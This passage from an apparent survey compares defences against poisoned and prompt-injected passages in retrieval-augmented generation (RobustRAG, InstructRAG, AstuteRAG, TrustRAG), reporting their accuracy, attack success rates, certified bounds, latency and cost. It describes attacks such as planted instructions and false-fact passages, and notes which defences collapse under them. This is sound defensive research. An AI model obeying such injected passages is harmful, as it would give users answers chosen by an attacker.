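Some of the difficulty has nothing to do with isolation. *RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested models that read the supplied passages together. Zeng and colleagues used a language model to extract facts from more than 400 documents on finance, economics and public policy, linked the facts in a graph, and generated questions from paths through it. The multi-hop questions follow a chain of two or three facts, combine several facts about one subject, or combine several subjects that share a connection. Zeng and colleagues discarded any set of facts that a single passage could cover, so these questions should need more than one. The test set has roughly 3,000 single-hop and 3,000 multi-hop questions, and about three quarters of the multi-hop ones are chains.

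They then added typos and irrelevant remarks to questions, reworded passages by translating them into another language and back, and removed the sentences or words that contained the answers. They also tested passages that real retrievers returned. Their definition of robustness depends on whether the model can answer correctly without retrieval. If it can, it should still do so whatever the passages contain. Otherwise, it should answer correctly when the passages contain the answer and respond that it lacks the information when they don't.

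The best of the nine models met this standard 57% of the time. Models scored lower on multi-hop questions than on single-hop ones, and the gap was wider for smaller models. The paper's abstract reports this for all three subject areas, but its results discussion reports it for "most domains".

These disturbances are accidents, not attacks. The metric also counts a model as less robust when it can't answer a question even from the correct, unaltered passages, so the score reflects difficulty as well as fragility. The finding does show that the accuracy lost to isolation should be measured against undefended RAG on the same questions, because a low score on multi-hop questions may only reflect their difficulty.

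### Measurements on HotpotQA

There is little direct evidence on how isolating defences handle multi-hop questions. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, and Tan and colleagues both compared their own defences with RobustRAG. Both used HotpotQA, a set of Wikipedia questions written to require multi-hop reasoning, along with Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a set of web search queries. Quan and colleagues sampled 100 questions from each dataset, retrieved ten passages per question and averaged three runs. Tan and colleagues retrieved eight passages, used keyword aggregation and averaged ten runs.

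The table shows benign accuracy on HotpotQA and how much it changed with RobustRAG. The last two columns give the change on the other datasets.

| Paper and model | HotpotQA, undefended | HotpotQA, RobustRAG | Change, HotpotQA | Change, Natural Questions | Change, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 73% | 57% | −16 points | −7 | +5 |
| Quan and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 55% | −21 points | −11 | −7 |
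| Quan and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B | 71% | 55% | −16 points | −6 | −1 |
| Tan and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 55% | 57% | +2 points | +6 | +3 |
| Tan and colleagues, Vicuna-7B | 55% | 44% | −11 points | −19 | −14 |

Quan and colleagues' results fit the expectation that multi-hop questions suffer most, since all three models had their largest loss on HotpotQA. Tan and colleagues' results don't fit it, because RobustRAG slightly improved Mistral-7B's accuracy on HotpotQA and lowered Vicuna-7B's less there than on the other two datasets.

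Mistral-7B with RobustRAG scored 57% in both papers, so for this model the results differ only for undefended RAG, which scored 73% in one paper and 55% in the other. Quan and colleagues gave the model two more passages than Tan and colleagues did. Tan and colleagues' standard prompt instructed it to say "I don't know" if it couldn't find the answer, which may have kept it from answering some questions correctly from memory. These differences may explain part of the 18-point gap.

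The 21-point loss for Llama-3.1-8B is also questionable. RobustRAG scored 55% on HotpotQA without an attack, but between 64% and 68% under three different attacks. Adding a false passage shouldn't improve accuracy, so the score without an attack may be too low. If it were 64%, the loss would be 12 points, about the same as on Natural Questions. Each score also has a margin of error of several points, because the sample was 100 questions.

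#### Do the questions need two passages?

Neither paper's description of its experiments mentions checking that the sampled questions needed more than one passage, and some HotpotQA questions clearly don't. One that Quan and colleagues use as an illustration asks which state had a mass killing on 1 October 2015 that was deadlier than one in Oakland in 2012. A single passage about the 2015 shooting would give the answer, Oregon, without the comparison to Oakland. Zeng and colleagues even say that HotpotQA lacked cross-document reasoning, although their own comparison of datasets lists it as multi-hop.

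Judging by the scores, many of the questions also seem easier than they look. If all of them needed two passages and the model always abstained when it had only one, RobustRAG would score no higher than the model does from memory. It answered between 44% and 57% correctly. Some of those answers may have come from memory, some from joined keywords and some from single passages that were enough. The papers' main comparisons don't include a score without retrieval, so they can't be used to separate these explanations. The losses on HotpotQA are probably smaller than they would be on questions that all need several passages. All five tests also used models with seven or eight billion parameters. A larger model might answer more of the questions from memory, which would make the loss look smaller without any improvement in the defence.

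#### Results under attack

The two papers agree better about attacks. The next table gives attack success rates with one malicious passage produced by the PoisonedRAG method.

| Paper and model | HotpotQA, undefended | HotpotQA, RobustRAG | Natural Questions, undefended | Natural Questions, RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 60% | 30% | 40% | 11% |
| Quan and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 23% | 38% | 6% |
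| Quan and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B | 61% | 34% | 39% | 18% |
| Tan and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 48% | 24% | 46% | 9% |
| Tan and colleagues, Vicuna-7B | 43% | 10% | 45% | 8% |

In all five tests, more attacks got past RobustRAG on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions, although the difference for Vicuna-7B is only two points. RobustRAG also prevented a smaller share of the attacks that succeeded without a defence on HotpotQA. With Mistral-7B, for example, it halved the attack success rate on HotpotQA in both papers, but cut it by more than 70% on Natural Questions.

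The Tabei example suggests that the attacker's keyword is more likely to survive the filter on multi-hop questions, because a PoisonedRAG passage supports a false answer to the whole question while honest passages produce fewer complete answers. Counts of how many isolated calls abstained would test this explanation, but the results tables don't give them. RobustRAG was still more accurate than no defence in all five HotpotQA tests with one malicious passage, by between 8 and 39 points.

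## How much accuracy is lost without an attack, and how much is kept under one?

Isolation should do the least harm when a single passage is enough to answer the question. Most tests of RobustRAG use such questions, about recent news or general knowledge. Some also ask for biographies, which depend more on combining passages. Without an attack, the measured effect of the defence on short answers ranges from a small gain to a loss of about ten points. The losses are mostly larger for biographies, and the papers agree more closely on them.

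### RobustRAG's own tests

Xiang and colleagues used only 100 questions from each question set and 50 biographies, because certification takes many model calls. Google Search supplied ten passages per question, each call contained one of them, and at most one was malicious. A short answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. For biographies, GPT-4 wrote a reference text from the person's Wikipedia page, and GPT-3.5 graded each response against it on a scale from 0 to 100. The models tested, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, are several generations old.

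The table gives scores without an attack. Decoding on biographies uses η = 1, the setting meant to preserve ordinary quality.

| Task and model | No retrieval | Undefended | Keywords | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, Mistral-7B | 8 | 69 | 71 | 62 |
| RealtimeQA, Llama-2-7B | 2 | 61 | 64 | 61 |
| RealtimeQA, GPT-3.5 | 2 | 65.4 | 56.4 | not tested |
| Natural Questions, Llama-2-7B | 10 | 57 | 56 | 53 |
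| Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 | 24.6 | 58.8 | 54.2 | not tested |
| Biographies, Mistral-7B | 59.4 | 78.4 | 64.8 | 71.2 |
| Biographies, Llama-2-7B | 19.6 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 70.6 |
| Biographies, GPT-3.5 | 12.6 | 76.6 | 59.4 | not tested |

With keyword aggregation, the two small models answered two or three more RealtimeQA questions in a hundred correctly than they did without a defence. The gain could easily be chance. It could also be real, because a model that reads an unhelpful passage on its own can abstain, whereas the same passage may distract it in a joint prompt.

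Xiang and colleagues describe the effect on short-answer accuracy as minimal, except for Mistral-7B's seven-point loss with decoding. But GPT-3.5, whose results are in an appendix, lost nine points on RealtimeQA. Accuracy fell less on multiple-choice questions. With voting, Llama-2-7B went from 79% to 78% and GPT-3.5 from 80.4% to 76.4%.

The biography scores look worse when compared with the model's score without retrieval. Retrieval raised Mistral-7B's score by 19 points, from 59.4 to 78.4. Keyword aggregation kept 5.4 of those points, and decoding kept 11.8. Llama-2-7B started from a much lower score, so retrieval added 52 points. Keyword aggregation kept almost 43 of them.

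### Where the accuracy goes

Part of the loss on biographies comes from the keyword threshold. The defaults for this task are α = 0.4 and β = 4, so when all ten calls answer, a phrase must appear in four answers to be kept. With the short-answer defaults it would need two. The filter therefore drops a true detail that only three of the ten pages mention, and less familiar facts in a biography often appear on that few pages. Differences in wording, as with "Sagarmatha" and "Everest", make the filter stricter still. The final call then has to write the biography from a sorted list of phrases. If a job title is kept without its dates, the model has to supply the dates from memory or leave them out.

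Decoding aggregation keeps the sentences intact, which probably explains its higher biography scores. Its losses come from tokens the model predicts without any passages, which become more common as η rises. For Mistral-7B, raising η from 1 to 4 lowered the ordinary biography score from 71.2 to 63.4 and raised the certifiable score from 45.6 to 51.2. Llama-2-7B's ordinary score fell by a similar amount, from 70.6 to 62.4, but its certifiable score rose only from 38.8 to 41.6. The certifiable scores at η = 1 come from samples that may miss the worst answer, so they may be too high but not too low, and the true gain from raising η may be larger.

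No-retrieval tokens can't explain Mistral-7B's loss on RealtimeQA, because at η = 0 the system uses them only to break ties. The loss might come from split support, where groups that agree on an answer begin it with different words. Suppose three groups begin their answer with "Mount", three begin with "Everest", and four have misread their passages and begin with "K2". "K2" has the largest total, although six of the ten groups were going to give the right answer. Keyword aggregation would count "Everest" six times and "K2" four times.

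### A rerun with larger losses

Shen and colleagues reran keyword aggregation as a baseline for their own defence. They again tested it without an attack and with ten passages from Google Search, but on 500 questions from Natural Questions instead of 100.

| Model | RealtimeQA, undefended → RobustRAG | Natural Questions, undefended → RobustRAG | Biographies, undefended → RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
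| Mistral-7B | 64 → 56 | 56.2 → 46.4 | 72.9 → 58.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 → 65 | 58.4 → 51.4 | 72.6 → 56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77 → 71 | 66.6 → 60.4 | 81 → 61.2 |

The two papers report similar losses on biographies. Mistral-7B lost 13.6 points in the original tests and 14.3 in the rerun, although the judge models and grading instructions differed. Their results for short answers differ, even on RealtimeQA, where Shen and colleagues used the same 100 questions. Mistral-7B gained two points there in the original tests and lost eight in the rerun. A faulty copy of the defence is unlikely to explain the difference, since three of RobustRAG's authors also worked on the rerun.

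Scoring is a more likely explanation. In the rerun, GPT-4o judged whether each answer was correct. Unlike string matching, a judge can accept a correct answer in unexpected wording and reject a response that names the right answer among several others. Keyword aggregation may produce more responses that name several answers, because its final prompt can contain several competing names. Between the original and the rerun, Mistral-7B's score on these questions dropped by 5 points without the defence and by 15 with it, which fits this explanation. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) also finds that the choice of scoring criterion can change how RAG defences rank.

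Other differences probably contributed. The rerun's prompt asked for an answer "with only keywords", its version of Mistral-7B may have been different, and a separate model reranked the passages. Many of those passages were short search-result snippets that broke off before the useful part. On average, only 31% of the passages for a Natural Questions item and 26% for a RealtimeQA item contained the answer verbatim. When only about three passages in ten support the answer, a few abstentions or unusual wordings can push the right keyword below the threshold.

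For Natural Questions, the larger losses are more convincing. Mistral-7B's accuracy dropped by 9.8 points, or 49 of 500 questions, which is too many to attribute to chance. Quan and colleagues, whose results appeared in the previous section, also measured losses of 6 to 11 points on this dataset with three other setups. For RealtimeQA, there is too little evidence to choose between a small gain and a moderate loss.

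### What the defence keeps under attack

Xiang and colleagues tested two attacks, each using one malicious passage among ten. In the first, the passage instructed the model to output a particular wrong answer. In the second, it presented that answer as fact. They repeated the malicious text ten times within each passage to strengthen the attack. The table compares undefended RAG with keyword aggregation.

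| Dataset, model and attack | Accuracy, undefended → keywords | Attack success rate, undefended → keywords |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, Mistral-7B, instruction | 5 → 72 | 66 → 15 |
| RealtimeQA, Mistral-7B, false fact | 16 → 72 | 80 → 15 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral-7B, instruction | 8 → 62 | 85 → 11 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral-7B, false fact | 41 → 64 | 37 → 12 |
| RealtimeQA, GPT-3.5, instruction | 10.2 → 52.6 | 82.2 → 5 |
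| RealtimeQA, GPT-3.5, false fact | 51.6 → 51.6 | 31.6 → 4.6 |
| Natural Questions, GPT-3.5, instruction | 11 → 53 | 67.8 → 5.2 |
| Natural Questions, GPT-3.5, false fact | 51.8 → 52.6 | 14.4 → 4.6 |

The defence helps a great deal against injected instructions. With it, Mistral-7B was about as accurate under attack as without an attack. On biographies, the attack success rate fell to zero in every test, because the attacker's phrase appears in only one answer and the threshold usually requires it to appear in more.

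The false-fact results for GPT-3.5 are less impressive. On RealtimeQA the attack success rate dropped by 27 points, but accuracy stayed at 51.6%. Other wrong answers or "I don't know" probably replaced many of the attacker's answers. This still helps if the attacker wanted to sell something, but the user is no better informed. Dahal and Xiong object to relying on attack success rates for this reason. They compare responses to the same questions with and without an attack, and with and without a defence, and find that defences can also introduce answers containing the attacker's target.

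#### Certified scores

Measured accuracy covers only the attacks tested, and the certifiable scores for one injected passage are much lower. The decoding figures for biographies use η = 4.

| Task and model | No retrieval | Keywords, certifiable | Decoding, certifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, Mistral-7B | 8 | 38 | 37 |
| RealtimeQA, Llama-2-7B | 2 | 34 | 31 |
| RealtimeQA, GPT-3.5 | 2 | 37.8 | not tested |
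| Natural Questions, Mistral-7B | 30 | 26 | 29 |
| Natural Questions, Llama-2-7B | 10 | 31 | 36 |
| Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 | 24.6 | 37 | not tested |
| Biographies, Mistral-7B | 59.4 | 46.6 | 51.2 |
| Biographies, Llama-2-7B | 19.6 | 46.4 | 41.6 |
| Biographies, GPT-3.5 | 12.6 | 24 | not tested |

For Mistral-7B with keyword aggregation on RealtimeQA, accuracy under the worst possible attack is between 38%, the certified lower bound, and 72%, the lowest accuracy measured under either tested attack. Voting on multiple-choice questions had much higher certifiable accuracy, at 69% to 71%.

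A model that never reads the passages can't be misled by them, so its ordinary score in the no-retrieval column is also its guaranteed score under attack. Mistral-7B would have had a stronger guarantee on biographies, and about the same one on Natural Questions, if it had ignored the search results. That would be a poor choice in practice, since retrieval with keyword aggregation doubled its ordinary accuracy on Natural Questions from 30% to 61%. The certified guarantee exceeds the no-retrieval score by the most on recent news, which the models could hardly answer from memory. Without retrieval, the models were instructed to say "I don't know" unless they were confident, so they might have scored higher if allowed to guess.

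#### When the protection is worth its price

The trade-off looks less favourable in the rerun, and it depends heavily on where the malicious passage ranks. With an injected instruction in the lowest-ranked passage, Mistral-7B's biography score fell to 11.5 without a defence, compared with 57.1 with RobustRAG. With the instruction in the top-ranked passage, RobustRAG made the biographies worse even under attack, scoring 56.5 compared with 65.5 without a defence.

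Newer models also resist some false facts without a defence. When Shen and colleagues planted a false passage at the top of the retrieved list, GPT-4o-mini answered 58.6% of Natural Questions correctly without a defence and 58% with RobustRAG. On RealtimeQA, it scored 45% without the defence and 67% with it. A plausible reason is that GPT-4o-mini had learned many of the Natural Questions answers in training, which helped it reject false ones, but had not learned the news covered by RealtimeQA.

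With GPT-4o-mini on RealtimeQA, the defence lowered accuracy by 6 points without an attack (77% to 71%) and raised it by 19 when the top passage contained an attacker's instruction (49% to 68%). At those rates, it raises average accuracy only if more than about 24% of questions, or 6/(6 + 19), are under attack. Very few search services are likely to face attacks on that scale. But average accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and a wrong answer chosen by an attacker can do more damage than an ordinary one.

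Accuracy also drops faster than it should when several passages are malicious. Shen and colleagues prepared a version of RealtimeQA in which every passage contained the right answer, then attacked the four lowest-ranked of ten. RobustRAG with Mistral-7B answered about 26% of the questions correctly, even though six of the ten passages were still clean. At the default threshold, appearing in two of the answers generated from individual passages is enough for a keyword to be kept, so the right and wrong keywords both reach the final prompt, without their counts. If the two competing answers had been clearly recognised, a simple vote would have favoured the right one six to four.

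### Defences that read the passages together

Several defences put passages into the same prompt despite the risk, and instruct the model to resolve conflicts between them. InstructRAG has the model explain which passages help answer the question. AstuteRAG first has the model write out relevant information from its training, then consolidate it with the passages and choose the most reliable answer. TrustRAG uses clustering to remove suspiciously similar passages, then has the model draw on its training to resolve the remaining conflicts.

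Quan and colleagues tested all three alongside RobustRAG. The table averages their results over three models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and two datasets, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. The attack is one PoisonedRAG passage among ten.

| Defence | Benign accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 77% | 56% | 36% |
| RobustRAG | 73% | 72% | 10% |
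| InstructRAG | 80% | 61% | 34% |
| AstuteRAG | 78% | 72% | 14% |
| TrustRAG | 77% | 76% | 15% |

InstructRAG had the best benign accuracy but offered little protection. AstuteRAG and TrustRAG avoided RobustRAG's loss of benign accuracy and were at least as accurate as RobustRAG under attack, although they returned the attacker's answer somewhat more often. On these numbers alone, TrustRAG would be the better choice for most purposes.

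None of the three has a certificate, however, so their accuracy under attack isn't guaranteed. When Shen and colleagues reran the tests with Llama-3.2-3B and an instruction injected into the top passage, AstuteRAG's accuracy on RealtimeQA fell from 66% to 3%, and InstructRAG's from 66% to 7%. Undefended RAG scored 48% under the same attack, and RobustRAG fell from 65% to 61%. Quan and colleagues had found AstuteRAG quite resistant to injected instructions with the larger Llama-3.1-8B, so its protection depends heavily on the model, the attack or both.

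TrustRAG has a different weakness, because it checks passages against what the model remembers and can therefore lose the most accuracy where retrieval is most needed. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested it without an attack on NeoQA, where the model scored only 3% without retrieval. Undefended RAG scored 29% and TrustRAG 6%, because TrustRAG discarded 91% of the retrieved passages. On HotpotQA, where the model could answer 37% of questions from memory, TrustRAG discarded only 13% of the passages, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In *SeCon-RAG* (2025), TrustRAG with GPT-4o still answered 80.9% of HotpotQA questions correctly at a poisoning level of 100%, presumably because the model knew the answers. RobustRAG's isolated calls don't have to compare passages with the model's memory, and on RealtimeQA it kept most of the benefit of retrieval.

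### More recent models

Better models are still vulnerable to the attacks. *DenialRAG* (2026) compares five kinds of malicious passage, including plain false statements, invented citations, instructions and supposed corrections of the right answer. The test used questions that the system answered correctly without an attack, and one of the five passages retrieved for each question was malicious. The table gives the attack success rates on Natural Questions, averaged over the five kinds.

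| Model | Undefended | RobustRAG | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 17% | 70% | 54% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 72% | 15% | 19% | 59% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 17% | 16% | 7% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 50% | 7% | 16% | 49% | 35% |

Undefended GPT-5.2 was about as vulnerable as Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023. The newer GPT-5.5, which *DenialRAG* tests only without a defence, gave the attacker's answer to 76% of these questions when the malicious passage was disguised as an update. But InstructRAG was far more effective with newer models, perhaps because they follow its instructions better. AstuteRAG worked very well with GPT-5.2 and hardly at all with DeepSeek-V4-flash. RobustRAG was the only one of the four defences that kept the attack success rate below 20% with every model in the table.

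RobustRAG might have done better with more passages, because its keyword filter removes nothing at the current default threshold when there are only five. The scoring also counts any response that contains the wrong answer, even if the response rejects that answer.

Stronger models help more when the attacker controls many passages. *GuardRAG* (2026) tests RobustRAG on HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO with three or five poisoned passages and a pool of ten candidates. With five poisoned passages, RobustRAG's accuracy was 30% to 38% using Llama-2-13B and 64% to 70% using GPT-4o. If all five were among the ten passages the system used, the unpoisoned passages were not a majority, and GPT-4o's advantage must have come largely from knowledge learned in training. InstructRAG with GPT-4o did about as well as RobustRAG against three poisoned passages, but against five, the attack success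 rate for InstructRAG rose to between 78% and 87%.

It is harder to tell whether the accuracy loss without an attack has shrunk, because *DenialRAG* gives only attack success rates for the defended systems. The best available comparison is between GPT-3.5 in the original tests and GPT-4o-mini in the rerun, though it is rough because the scoring differed. The loss fell from 9 points to 6 on RealtimeQA, but rose from 4.6 to 6.2 on Natural Questions and from 17.2 to 19.8 on biographies.

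## What does separate processing cost in time and money?

Isolation also takes more time and money, because the system calls the model ten or eleven times per question, while undefended RAG calls it once. Users notice the latency. Operators pay for input tokens (the text the model reads) and output tokens (the text it generates), and both can multiply even when latency hardly changes. Each defended question also uses more of a server's capacity, so a busy server can answer fewer questions per minute (its throughput).

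### Why ten calls don't take ten times as long

A language model handles a request in two stages, as Juravsky, Brown and colleagues explain in *Hydragen* (2024). It first processes the whole prompt at once, which is called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time, with one pass through the model per token, which is called decoding. For small workloads, a decoding pass spends much of its time reading the model's parameters from GPU memory. A server can produce the next token of ten answers in the same pass and read the parameters only once, so ten short answers may take little longer than one.

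Each isolated prompt is shorter than a standard RAG prompt because it contains only a tenth of the retrieved text. If the isolated calls run in parallel, latency is roughly the time of the slowest call plus the aggregation. Voting and decoding aggregation don't need a final call, but keyword aggregation does, and that call can't start until the isolated calls have finished, so the user waits for two rounds of generation.

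Waiting for the slowest call can be a problem when the system reaches the model through another company's API. Suppose 1% of calls stall, independently of each other. Without the defence, a question needs one call and has a 1% chance of delay. With ten calls, the chance that at least one stalls is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%. The system could count a late answer as an abstention, but the certificates assume that every benign answer arrives.

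Parallel calls also need spare capacity. On a busy server, the ten calls take places that other users' requests could have filled. Each call needs memory for its KV cache, which holds intermediate results (keys and values) for every token so the model can avoid recomputing them. With many requests at once, these caches can take more memory than the model itself and limit how many requests fit on the GPU. A defence that adds half a second on an idle machine may therefore add much more at peak times, or force the operator to buy more machines.

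### Counting the tokens

Let s be the number of tokens in the repeated instruction, question and examples, and p the number in each passage. A joint prompt with k passages contains s + kp tokens. Isolated prompts contain k(s + p) tokens in total, and keyword aggregation adds a final call with about s tokens plus the keywords.

The table works this out for ten passages of 200 tokens each and 50 tokens of keywords. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements.

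| Input tokens | s = 100 (no examples) | s = 900 (several examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint prompt | 2,100 | 2,900 |
| Ten isolated prompts | 3,000 | 11,000 |
| Final call | 150 | 950 |
| Isolated prompts and final call | 3,150 | 11,950 |
| Ratio to joint prompt | 1.5 | 4.1 |

As k grows, the ratio levels off towards 1 + s/p, which is 1.5 for the short prompt and 5.5 for the long one. The ratio therefore depends mainly on how long the repeated text is compared with a passage. Isolation adds relatively few tokens for long passages with a brief instruction, and relatively many for search snippets with many examples. Larger groups reduce the repetition, because the system repeats s once per group. With ω = 2 and s = 900, the total falls from 11,950 to 7,450 tokens.

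Separate processing also multiplies output tokens. If every answer is the same length, keyword aggregation generates eleven times as many output tokens as a single call. The real factor is usually lower because abstentions and the lists of phrases that RobustRAG uses for biographies are short. The extra output could matter more with models that reason at length before answering, since they would generate that reasoning in every call.

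Running the calls in parallel saves time but no money, because OpenAI bases its token charge on the numbers of input, cached input and output tokens, not on elapsed time. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price page listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If each answer has 20 tokens, the long prompt costs 2.4 cents per question without a defence and 10.4 cents with one. The short prompt costs 1.8 cents without a defence and 3.4 cents with one. Its cost grows 1.9 times while its input grows only 1.5 times, because output tokens are five times as expensive as input tokens. For a million questions with the long prompt, the defence adds about $80,000, or about $20,000 with GPT-6.2 Sol, which costs a quarter as much per token.

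### Measured latency

Xiang and colleagues timed RobustRAG with Mistral-7B on one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, using ten passages and ω = 1. The table shows the average time per question and its ratio to the time for undefended RAG.

| Task and number of examples in the prompt | Undefended | Keywords | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, one example | 0.44 s | 1.22 s (2.77×) | 0.51 s (1.16×) |
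| RealtimeQA, four examples | 0.46 s | 1.68 s (3.65×) | 1.32 s (2.87×) |
| Biographies, one example | 7.69 s | 14.90 s (1.94×) | 9.62 s (1.25×) |

Voting on multiple-choice questions, with no examples in the prompt, took 0.62 seconds compared with 0.38 for undefended RAG, or 1.63 times as long.

Going from one example to four added only 0.02 seconds to undefended RAG, which processes the examples once. It added 0.46 seconds to keyword aggregation and 0.81 to decoding aggregation, because every isolated call has to process them. On biographies, keyword aggregation took 1.94 times as long as undefended RAG, as expected from two rounds of generation. The ratios alone can mislead, because this slowdown added more than seven seconds, while the 3.65-fold slowdown on RealtimeQA added only 1.2.

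Shen and colleagues timed *ReliabilityRAG*, which checks the isolated answers for contradictions and then reads the surviving passages together. They also used one A100 and RealtimeQA, and they report medians because unrelated system stalls occasionally produced very long times. Medians describe a typical question well, but they don't show the slow cases that users of a live service would complain about.

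| Passages and model | Undefended, total | *ReliabilityRAG*, total | Isolated calls | Contradiction checks | Final call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, Mistral-7B | 0.17 s | 0.61 s | 0.27 s | 0.03 s | 0.17 s |
| 10, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.11 s | 0.41 s | 0.16 s | 0.03 s | 0.11 s |
| 50, Mistral-7B | 0.25 s | 1.32 s | 0.38 s | 0.04 s | 0.24 s |
| 50, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.15 s | 0.92 s | 0.20 s | 0.03 s | 0.11 s |

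The contradiction checks take almost no time, and choosing a consistent set of passages takes less than 0.005 seconds. Shen and colleagues identify the isolated calls as the main overhead. But with 50 passages and Mistral-7B, the listed stages add up to only 0.66 of the 1.32 seconds. Medians of separate stages needn't add up exactly, but that alone can't explain such a large gap. For 50 passages, the defence also samples small sets of passages and generates an answer from each. Generating these answers may account for much of the missing time, but the breakdown has no column for it.

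Undefended Mistral-7B took 0.17 seconds in these tests and about 0.45 seconds in Xiang and colleagues' tests, although both used the same type of GPU and questions from the same dataset. Differences in software and prompts can therefore affect the time as much as the defence does, so times from different papers aren't directly comparable.

#### Much slower results

Tan and colleagues measured far longer times for RobustRAG. They averaged the times over 100 questions per dataset on a server with four A100s, using eight passages and Mistral-7B by default.

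| Dataset | RobustRAG, keywords | AstuteRAG | InstructRAG | *PRA-RAG* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 27.0 s | 13.7 s | 6.9 s | 6.0 s |
| MS MARCO | 26.4 s | 13.8 s | 7.2 s | 6.2 s |
| HotpotQA | 25.9 s | 16.8 s | 7.0 s | 6.2 s |

RobustRAG took about 16 times as long in this comparison as in its developers' slowest short-answer test. Making the isolated calls one after another would explain part of the difference. The setup also seems to have been slow in general, since InstructRAG took seven seconds. The comparison doesn't include undefended RAG, so it can't show how much time any of the defences added.

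*PRA-RAG*, Tan and colleagues' own defence, was the fastest in this comparison, but its advantage depends on retrieving few passages. It compares combinations of three passages numerically before the model generates an answer, and the number of combinations rises from 56 with eight passages to 220 with twelve and 560 with sixteen. The time per question on Natural Questions rose from 6 seconds to 18 and then 68. Testing a random sample of 200 combinations reduced the time for sixteen passages to 11 seconds. By contrast, doubling the number of passages only doubles the number of isolated calls.

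*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), which introduces a filter called RAGDefender, reports that RobustRAG with LLaMA-7B took 10.8 seconds and cost $1.56 "per iteration", compared with 0.76 seconds and less than a cent for RAGDefender. With LLaMA-13B, RobustRAG's figures rose to 23.4 seconds and $2.25. These prices are hard to take as the cost of one question, because $1.56 for 10.8 seconds would imply a machine that costs over $500 an hour. The prices and times probably cover different amounts of work.

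#### How much the delay matters

Shen and colleagues argue that less than a second of filtering is negligible when elaborate RAG systems take several seconds or even minutes. Some systems are that slow. *Architecture Matters* (2026) reports a median latency of 6.4 seconds for ordinary RAG, 11.0 for a version in which the model acts as an agent with tools, and 79.5 for the slowest design it tests. An extra second would hardly be noticeable in any of them.

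But the extra time was so short partly because Xiang et al. and Shen et al. timed models with only three to seven billion parameters. If a large model takes six seconds to answer, a round of isolated calls to the same model may also take several seconds. The added delay is proportionally smaller when the isolated answers are short and the final step is long. For example, a filter that runs before a minute of analysis might add only a few per cent to the wait.

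### What an API makes impractical

Decoding aggregation was the faster of RobustRAG's two methods for open questions, but it is hard to use through an API. With GPT-3.5, Xiang and colleagues could get probabilities for only one next token per API call, so each token of the answer needs a new round of calls. Requesting longer continuations wouldn't solve this, because a group's later probabilities are useful only while its own continuation matches the tokens the aggregation chooses.

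With ten groups, a 20-token answer needs at least 200 calls, one per group for each token. At 1,100 tokens per prompt, the input totals 220,000 tokens and would cost $1.76 at GPT-6.2 Astra's standard rate, compared with 2.4 cents for an undefended answer. A 500-token biography needs 5,000 calls and would cost more than $44. On an operator's own hardware, the model keeps the keys and values for each prompt and processes only the newest token at each step. An API provider's cache can also lower the price this way, but the system must still wait for 20 successive rounds of calls for the 20-token answer.

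Built-in search tools also make it harder to isolate passages. OpenAI's web search tool feeds the retrieved text to the model alongside the developer's prompt, so a developer who wants isolation would normally have to retrieve the passages separately and call the model without that tool.

Certification can require even more computation, but it runs only on test questions, so users never wait for it. A new model, prompt or threshold requires a new evaluation, but the computation needed doesn't grow with the number of users. RobustRAG's slowdown on live questions is small compared with that of randomized smoothing, a common way to certify image classifiers. Xiang and colleagues say randomized smoothing needs more than 100 times the usual computation.

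### Sharing the repeated text

Most of the extra input is repeated text that only needs to be processed once. A language model normally processes text from left to right, so the keys and values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If ten prompts start with the same 900 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are identical, and a server can reuse them. This doesn't weaken isolation, because the shared text comes before any passage and nothing the attacker writes can affect its keys and values.

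Prompt order determines how much the calls can share. RobustRAG's prompts start with the examples, then give the passage, and put the instruction and question last, so only the examples and a short heading can be shared. If the instruction and question also came before the passage, the ten calls could share all of s. The server would then have to process and store s + kp tokens for the isolated calls, the same number as for the joint prompt. With s = 900, that is 2,900 tokens instead of 11,000. The only extra tokens would come from the final call and the additional output.

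#### On the operator's own hardware

Storing the shared text once saves memory, but in many systems the GPU still reads it again for each answer at every decoding step. Hydragen, the method developed by Juravsky and colleagues, avoids this. It splits attention, the operation by which each new token draws on earlier ones, into a part for the shared text and a part for the rest. Let O₁ and O₂ be the results of the two parts, and Z₁ and Z₂ the sums used to normalise them. The full result is then

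(Z₁O₁ + Z₂O₂) / (Z₁ + Z₂).

This is mathematically the same as computing attention over the whole prompt, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. The method is faster because the GPU can handle the shared part for all answers in one large matrix multiplication, an operation modern GPUs have specialised hardware for.

In tests with CodeLlama-13B, Hydragen achieved up to 32 times the throughput of vLLM, a widely used system for running language models. When the server was generating many answers at once, lengthening the shared text from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens reduced Hydragen's throughput by less than 15% and the baselines' by over 90%. An operator with enough traffic could therefore add many examples to the prompt without losing much capacity.

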